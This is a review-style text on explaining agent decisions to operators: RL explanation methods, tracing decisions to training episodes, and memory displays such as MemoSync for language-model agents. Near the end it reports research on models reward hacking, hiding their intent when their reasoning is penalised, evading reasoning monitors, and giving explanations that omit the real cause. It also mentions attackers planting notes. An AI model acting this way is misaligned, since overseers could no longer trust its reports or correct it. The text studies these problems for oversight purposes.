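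Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. But the language model had seen only descriptions of what the agent observed, did and scored, not the network's calculations, so its explanations were guesses from behaviour, like those of a person watching the video. According to one summary, an agent frequently checked for walls, but none of the experts who reviewed that claim agreed with it. Such errors were rare, and a current model might make fewer, since Admoni and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, which is several generations old. Even a better model would still have to infer the agent's reasons from its behaviour.

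Most summaries cover a single agent, but an operator may work with several. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested summaries of how a group of agents divides up its tasks. The 20 participants answered questions about the agents' coordination better with these summaries than with a baseline summary, and took about the same time. The study was an online survey, so it doesn't show that people could use the summaries while doing another job.

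Better understanding also doesn't guarantee better-calibrated trust. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) used altered images to show how a scene would have to change for the agent to act differently. These images come closer to showing a cause than clips do, because they link a change in the scene to a change in the action. People understood the agents' strategies significantly better with them than with an earlier method of the same kind, but their trust was no better calibrated.

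*CausalXRL* (2026) draws the causes of an agent's behaviour as a graph, either in general or for a particular situation. Experts rated the graphs of particular situations 4.63 on average for helping them understand the agents and 4.75 for consistency with the agents' strategies. They were less satisfied with the general graph, which didn't show the direction of each effect. One expert agreed with leaving this out, since an average can mislead when a feature's effect depends on the situation. The ratings measure what the experts thought of the explanations, not whether they would have caught an agent's mistake.

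### Tracing a decision to the episodes behind it

A more direct way to find out which past episodes caused a decision is to remove some of them and see whether the decision changes. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, did this for agents that learn only from recordings. Retraining an agent once for every possible set of episodes would take far too long, so they worked with groups:

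1. A neural network converts each trajectory into a list of numbers.
2. A clustering program puts trajectories with similar numbers into the same group.
3. The method describes the whole collection of trajectories with a single list of numbers, and does the same for the collection without each group.
4. It trains a new agent on each reduced collection, keeping all other settings the same.
5. For a given decision, it checks what each new agent would do. The groups whose removal changes the action most become candidates. If there are several, the method picks the one whose removal changes the description of the collection least.

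In an invented example, an agent recommends three squads for a crowd, and its training episodes form three groups:

| Group removed | New agent's choice | Change in the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile crowds | Two squads | 0.30 |
| Converging crowds | Two squads | 0.10 |
| Peaceful crowds | Three squads | 0.20 |

Removing either of the first two groups changes the decision, but the method credits the converging crowds because removing them changes the collection less. An operator would see those episodes and might never learn that the hostile ones mattered just as much. The method can also miss a cause altogether. If two groups each taught the agent the same lesson, removing either one leaves the decision unchanged, so neither becomes a candidate.

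This is the only one of the four approaches that selects episodes by testing their effect on a decision, so it can find causes that a similarity map would miss. In a simple grid game, Deshmukh and colleagues traced a move partly to an episode that was nowhere near the agent's current square. However, the test applies to whole groups. The method then shows the viewer the three trajectories that best match the present situation, taken from a group that may have influenced the decision.

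The test is more convincing in the grid game than in the submarine game Seaquest. In the grid game, removing a group changed the agent's action in only 2% to 14% of situations, so a change was informative. In Seaquest, removing any of the eight groups changed the action in 90% to 94% of situations. Two agents choosing at random among the game's 18 possible actions would disagree about 94% of the time. Almost every group in Seaquest is therefore a candidate for almost every decision, and the tie-break in the fifth step mostly determines which one is chosen. The published figures support this, since the two groups whose removal changed the collection least received 57% of the attributions.

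The agents trained without those two groups also predicted slightly higher rewards than the original agent, which is odd if the episodes were important. Retraining the agent on the complete collection with a different random starting point would be a useful check. If its actions changed just as often, the changes in Seaquest would be weak evidence that the removed episodes mattered.

Deshmukh and colleagues also tested whether people agreed with the method about what caused a move. Ten people who knew the grid game picked the trajectory they thought best explained a move, and 70% of the time they picked one the method had chosen. The researchers attribute the other 30% to people failing to identify the real influences. But this assumes that the method was right, which a sceptic would want to test.

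*'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, a reproducibility study by Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), found partial support for the original paper's technical claims. It could not support the claim that people correctly identify the episodes the method credits for a decision, because the original experiments were too limited.

*Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) traces actions to shorter segments rather than whole trajectories, because a long trajectory may contain several different behaviours. A short segment would also be quicker for an operator to watch than a whole episode. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) extends the tracing of decisions to agents that are still learning from their own actions, and *TREX* (2026) extends it to agents with several objectives.

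An operator could in principle use this kind of tracing during a task, because the slow part, training the extra agents, happens in advance, and checking what each would do takes little time. But the participants in the human study judged moves in a grid game. They weren't relying on the agent or having to decide whether to accept its advice.

### Sorting episodes for review after a mission

Designers can give an agent a separate memory of specific events instead of reconstructing its experience from a network. Davis and Schleisman (2024), in *Integrating Episodic and Semantic Memory in Machine Teammates*, propose this for helicopter air ambulances. Each record is a 120-second stretch of flight, described by measures such as how much the speed varied and how far the helicopter strayed from its heading. The memory keeps the original flights, so a crew could open one and compare it in detail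 with their own flight. They couldn't do this with R-CAST's experiences, which are general patterns.

The memory arranges the flights on a *self-organising map*, a grid of cells in which similar records end up close together. Each cell has its own typical values for the measures. When a flight comes in, the program finds the cell with the closest values and moves that cell's values towards the flight's:

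new value = old value + rate × (flight's value − old value)

Suppose a cell has a heading error of 4 degrees, the flight has one of 8 degrees, and the learning rate is 0.25. The cell's value becomes 4 + 0.25 × (8 − 4) = 5 degrees. The values of neighbouring cells also move towards the flight's. After many flights, nearby cells have similar values, and the program groups them into clusters. When reviewing a mission, a crew could see which cluster their flight belongs to and which past flights were most like it.

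The map shows which flights are similar, but not why. For instance, Davis and Schleisman found that heading errors were larger on flights in which an obstacle had forced the pilot to turn. The measures of flying don't include obstacles, so a crew that looked only at the map might blame the pilot. To find the reason, they would have to examine the flights themselves.

The map can also help the agent choose its own further training. If an agent's flights were in cluster 8 before a type of training and in cluster 15 afterwards, the memory records an arrow from 8 to 15, labelled with the name of the training. The agent can use these arrows to predict what the same training would do for another agent in cluster 8. When it chooses training this way, the arrow is a real cause of its choice, much as a matched experience is in R-CAST. A crew could inspect the arrow and object to the choice before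 the training began.

Davis and Schleisman tested these predictions in simulation, with a map built from 100,000 flights. On average, the predicted flight was less than one cell away from the flight that followed. Clusters had about 33 cells each, so the prediction was usually in the right cluster. But the types of training were artificial, and the researchers had assigned their effects to the clusters at random. The test therefore shows that the system can learn programmed effects, but it doesn't show that the system could predict how real training would change an agent or a pilot.

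No crews took part in the test. Operators rarely have time to open several flights and argue about them during a task, but they would in a review after a mission. To find out whether the map helps, experimenters could give some crews the map and others the same flights in date order, then compare how well each group predicts the agent's mistakes on the next mission.

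## What can be shown when the agent is a language model that keeps notes?

A language model is a neural network that produces text. Most of what it has learned is in its weights, which nobody can read directly. But many agents built on language models also keep notes. A coding agent, for example, may note that a project stores its prices in whole cents, and fetch the note the next time it works on payments. Part of such an agent's experience is therefore in plain words, as R-CAST's is.

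The agent's experience is stored in three places. The record of the current run contains the user's instructions, the agent's messages, the commands it has run and their results. The saved notes come from earlier runs. The weights hold whatever the model retained from training.

A person can read the agent's conversation and notes, but they aren't always complete. In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who use coding agents, and point out that agents lose earlier parts of a long conversation when they compress it. The content of notes can also end up in the model's weights. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) argues that deleting a memory must still have an effect after the agent has absorbed the content into its weights. Otherwise, the note would disappear from the screen while the agent kept acting on it.

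### How the agent picks its notes

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent with thousands of notes has to select a few. A common method works like this:

1. When the agent saves a note, a second neural network converts it into an *embedding*, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. When a new request comes in, the same network converts the request.
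3. The program calculates how similar the request is to each note.
4. It combines the similarity with the note's recency and importance to get a score.
5. It copies the notes with the highest scores into the model's input, next to the request, and the model writes its answer.

The usual measure in the third step is *cosine similarity*, which compares the directions of two lists, *q* for the request and *n* for the note:

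similarity = (q · n) / (|q| |n|)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides that sum by the product of the lists' lengths. The lists (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

The score is then a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × similarity + w₂ × recency + w₃ × importance

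Recency typically shrinks by a fixed percentage every hour or day. Importance is a rating that the model itself often assigns when it saves the note.

In an invented example, a language-model aid advises a cadet about a medium-sized crowd with a hostile activist near a school. The weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and recency falls by 2% a day.

| Note | Age | Similarity | Recency | Importance | Score |
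|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two squads dispersed a medium crowd with a hostile activist at the school | 40 days | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| New order: send at least three squads wherever there is a known agitator | 2 days | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| The north gate of the school is blocked | 1 day | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.4 | 0.58 |

The top note is out of date because the new order overrides it. If the program fetches only one note, the model never receives the order and will probably recommend two squads. If it fetches two notes, the model may work out that the order takes priority.

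Equal weights would rank the new order first, with 0.82 against 0.72, but they would also rank old notes lower even when they are still valid, such as a safety rule from last year. No part of the score measures whether a note is still true. A cancelled instruction can still score high on similarity, because it and its cancellation are about the same thing and tend to have similar embeddings.

An R-CAST display could mark which cues hold and which fail. An embedding has no named cues, so a display can show a note's text, age and score, but the user has to work out how the note resembles the current situation. Some products put every saved note into the model's input each time, so they have no match to display.

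### What a user could catch

If the screen showed the first note and its date, a cadet who had heard about the new order could object. A cadet who hadn't would also need to see the second note. A display should therefore include the notes that ranked just below those selected, much as an R-CAST display could show the next-closest match alongside the matched experience.

The developers Zhang and colleagues interviewed described similar faults. Old notes kept affecting the agent's work, and rules from one project carried over into another. One developer opened his agent's memory during the interview and found more than a thousand lines. Nine of the 12 said they could see the stored notes but not which ones the agent had selected, so they couldn't judge the selection. Seven had asked the agent to repeat what it remembered, but this is a weak check because an agent that has failed to fetch a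 note will probably also leave it out of its answer.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports related complaints from people who use chatbots with memory. They said the system remembered things wrongly or applied them in the wrong context. They wanted to view, edit and delete individual memories, and to know how memories influence answers. One asked for a timer that deletes memories automatically. A 30-day timer would have removed the outdated note about the two squads, but it would also have removed last year's safety rule.

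An attacker may also plant notes, as *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* warns. A user who reads the fetched notes might notice one they don't recognise.

### Interfaces for notes and runs

In *Memory Sandbox*, Huang and Kamana (2023) presented a conversational agent's memories as objects that users could view, edit, summarise and share between conversations. They argued that people who can't see what an agent remembers form a poor mental model of it, and that conversations then break down.

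*AgentLens* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) displays the events of a simulation run instead of the agents' notes. It is designed for simulations in which many language-model agents interact in a small society. A timeline summarises the events at several levels of detail, and users can trace an agent's action back to earlier behaviour that may have caused it. Lu and colleagues report a user study that supports the system's effectiveness and usability, but the participants were analysing a simulation and didn't have to decide whether to follow an agent's advice.

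*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) proposes that users should be able to inspect and edit what an agent has stored or inferred about them, and that regulation should stop companies from hiding these controls deep in a settings menu. It gives the coding tool Cursor as an example of a product that has them.

More recent displays show more of the stages a note goes through. *MemLens* (2026) has three linked views, which show how the system values each memory, how it organises the memories it keeps, and how it uses them in a reply. Its developers demonstrated it as a study aid, with more than 2,000 conversations in which a language model played a student. The demonstration shows that the views work together, but gives little evidence of whether real students would understand them.

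*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an examination of AI companions, identifies a gap in most of these displays. If users can see a memory store at all, they see its contents at one moment, but not what the agent discarded or whether it ever reinforced a memory. If an agent discarded its notes on failures, users would see only successes, as they do with R-CAST.

MemoSync, the system that Zhang and colleagues built after their interviews, follows notes through a whole task:

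- *Before the agent starts*, it proposes new notes and points out old ones that look outdated or contradictory, and the developer approves or rejects each change. It then lists the notes it plans to use, with a line on how it expects to use each one. The developer can add or remove notes.
- *While the agent works*, its messages cite the notes it is applying. The developer can stop it at a citation and correct it.
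- *Afterwards*, an audit labels each note as violated, influential, not applicable or without visible effect.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an online shop whose notes require prices in whole cents. The agent charges 12.5 instead of 1250 for a $12.50 order. The agent doesn't mention the rule, but the audit detects the violation. The developer then makes the rule compulsory for the next task.

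### A test with 132 people

Zhang and colleagues compared MemoSync with two simpler arrangements in an online experiment. Each of the three groups had 44 people who had used AI coding assistants before. In the *automatic* group, the agent managed its own notes, and participants could read a summary of them and ask for changes. In the *shared file* group, participants and the agent could both edit the notes in a text file. Everyone used the same coding agent to work on an apartment rental and a car rental web application, with two sessions on each. The whole study took about two hours.

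After each session, participants saw every stored note. They rated how well each note matched what they wanted the agent to store, how accurately they thought the agent remembered it, and how much they thought the agent had applied it.

| Measure | Automatic | Shared file | MemoSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the finished applications | 47.7% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
| Notes said what participants wanted | 77.6% | 66.2% | 88.0% |
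| Participants knew what the notes said | 87.1% | 76.2% | 93.6% |
| Error in judging how far the agent applied a note (ratings from 1 to 5) | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Times each person checked the memory | 7.3 | 8.7 | 70.3 |

MemoSync differed significantly from both alternatives on every row. A combined measure of how well the notes matched participants' wishes also counted whether each note applied to the right project or session. On that measure, MemoSync beat the shared file (69.0% against 50.0%) but was not significantly better than the automatic memory (p = 0.101).

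Users of the shared file could read everything the agent had, word for word, but knew the least about it. People who had only a summary did better. Zhang and colleagues think that participants lost track of the file as it grew, which fits what the 12 developers had told them. An operator with access to a complete store may have the same problem, so it is probably better to show them the few records that matter now.

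The measures of knowledge need careful interpretation, however, because every note in the questionnaire was fully stored. The correct answer to the question about the agent's memory of the text was therefore always 5 out of 5, and someone who assumed that the agent remembered everything would have got a perfect score. The attention checks removed people who hadn't read the questions, but not people who trusted the agent completely. A fairer test would include some notes that the agent had lost or changed.

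Users' error in judging how far the agent applied a note has a similar weakness as a measure. The agent applied most notes well in all three groups, averaging at least 89.9% of the maximum score. A user who answered 5 every time would therefore have been wrong by only about 0.4 points on average, roughly the same as the two comparison groups. MemoSync's users made smaller errors, but this may be partly because their agent followed the notes more closely.

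It is also unclear how much of the higher task score came from showing people the notes. MemoSync made extra calls to the model to extract notes, select them and check the results. Its users were already ahead in the first session, when there was little past experience to draw on. Reviewing the notes may have helped them state their requirements clearly, or the agent may have worked from better notes. Zhang and colleagues use a statistical model to argue that better knowledge of the memory led to a better match with people's wishes. But both measures come from ratings that the same people gave to the same notes, so a generous rater would score highly on both. A fourth group, with all of MemoSync's processing but no view of it, would have separated the effect of showing the notes from that of the extra processing.

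MemoSync's users checked the memory about eight to ten times as often as the other participants, but they didn't rate the work as harder or take significantly longer. This agrees with the earlier experiments on transparency, in which workload ratings rarely rose. But MemoSync's users could take their time over each note, unlike an operator with twelve threats on the map.

### A week of ordinary work

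Nine developers then used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. One saw the agent cite the wrong note and stopped it immediately. Another left the agent working while he wrote a paper, and came back to find that the audit had flagged a note the agent hadn't followed. He said he would previously have missed this. A display of experience should help people catch errors like these, but nobody counted how many the developers missed.

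Six of the nine let the agent work for longer stretches as the week went on. One explained that he "gradually felt confident enough to delegate complex tasks to it". Without a record of how often the agent was right, the study can't show whether this was well-founded trust or the start of overreliance. Several developers also wanted fewer requests for confirmation. This was reasonable for simple instructions, but fewer confirmations would also have given them fewer chances to notice a bad note.

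Neither the experiment nor the week of use included a standard test of situation awareness or a trust questionnaire. The experimenters also didn't plant wrong notes to see whether people would reject them. So there still seems to be no evidence on whether visible notes lead to calibrated trust in a language-model agent.

*Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent* (Li and Nakahara, 2026) provides a suitable method for calculating reliance from an agent's log. The agent in the study proposes parallel-coordinates plots of factory data and remembers which ones the analyst accepted or rejected. Li and Nakahara calculate the analyst's acceptance rate separately for good and bad proposals, which is similar to the acceptance gap. When they made a simulated analyst more inclined to accept proposals, the measure correctly detected the change.

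Keeping the analyst's judgements also reduced the number of corrections needed to reach a good plot, from 2.18 in the first session to 0.70 in the fifth. Without them, the number rose from 1.95 to 2.47. All the analysts were simulated, so Li and Nakahara leave trust for a later study with people. Such a study would also need to test whether people check the agent less as it needs fewer corrections, even though its older notes are going out of date.

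### A reason on the screen may not be the cause

Language-model agents can also explain themselves in words. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, and MemoSync's agent cites its notes as it works. Anyone can read these explanations, but they are more text from the same model, and they may leave out what influenced its behaviour or include something that made no difference.

To test whether a model's explanation reveals what influenced its answer, researchers add a cue to the question, such as a hint that a particular answer is correct. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its explanation mentions the cue. For many kinds of cue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, never mentioned it. Models trained to reason at length before answering did so much more often, though the rate varied with the kind of cue. A fetched note could have the same effect as the hint.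 For example, the outdated note could lead the aid to recommend two squads, while its explanation mentions only the size of the crowd.

Another test measures how often a model makes up reasons to fit its answer. GPT-4o-mini did this in 13% of cases, Claude 3.5 Haiku in 7%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with written reasoning switched on, in 0.04%. These models are all old now. Sonnet's low rate is encouraging, but the test used general questions, and the rate may be higher on tasks where a model could benefit from leaving out its real reason.

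Training can create this situation. Developers sometimes find a model *reward hacking*, which means taking a shortcut that earns a good grade without doing the task properly. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model for writing about such shortcuts in its reasoning doesn't stop most of the misbehaviour and leads the model to hide its intent.

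Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures for the effect from a small training run that didn't contribute to any released model. Over the run, words connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

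A display of that reasoning would be misleading, as a rough calculation shows. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the 26% rise in signs of shortcuts reflects a real rise to 126, then the number it took without mentioning them would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the displayed reasoning would have seen less talk of shortcuts and concluded that the model was improving.

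For this reason, OpenAI recommends against putting strong pressure on the reasoning. It suggests that a separate model could summarise the raw text if that text is unfit for users. The summary may be easier to follow, but it can introduce errors in addition to any already in the reasoning.

Written reasoning can still be useful. The blogger thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's finished model can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, but that doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. Written reasoning should therefore be most informative when a model needs it to work out the answer. It is less reliable as an account of an easy decision, such as how many squads to send to a crowd.

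### What a retrieval log can settle

A defender of displayed notes can reply that the list of fetched notes doesn't depend on the model's account of itself, because the program that copies the notes into the model's input can record exactly what it copied. An operator can check that log to see whether the model had the outdated note, and can check the log and the rest of the input to see whether it had the new order about three squads.

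MemoSync's screen combines a record of the notes that went into each task with two weaker kinds of evidence, the agent's citations and an audit of the finished work. The citations are the agent's own report and can be misleading. In one of Zhang and colleagues' illustrations, the agent cites a rule that totals must come from stored prices but breaks it by reading the total from the customer's request. A separate branch of the same coding agent carries out the audit, so the audit doesn't rely on the agent's report but may share its blind spots. MemoSync labels each verdict as self-reported or found by the audit, which helps users judge how far to rely on it.

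A log shows which notes the model received but not which ones it used, so a long list hardly narrows down the cause of a mistake. In the experiment's automatic group, for example, the program gave the agent all its active notes, up to 50, at the start of every task.

But with a complete log, a developer can test a note's influence by running the model several times with the note and several times without it. Repeated runs are necessary because a model can give different answers to the same input. Suppose the aid recommends two squads in 18 of 20 runs with the outdated note, and in 3 of 20 without it. The note clearly affected the advice, even if the aid's explanation didn't mention it. If the aid still recommended two squads in 17 of 20 runs without the note, the note would have had little influence, even though it was on the screen.

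This takes much less computation than removing episodes from the training of a reinforcement-learning agent, because nobody has to retrain anything. But it can also miss a note's influence when other notes give the same advice, so the developer has to remove all of those notes at once. Forty extra runs may also take too long for a cadet with a crowd approaching the school. The program could instead run the test in advance for common situations, or afterwards for advice that turned out to be wrong, and mark the notes that had led the agent to give wrong advice before.
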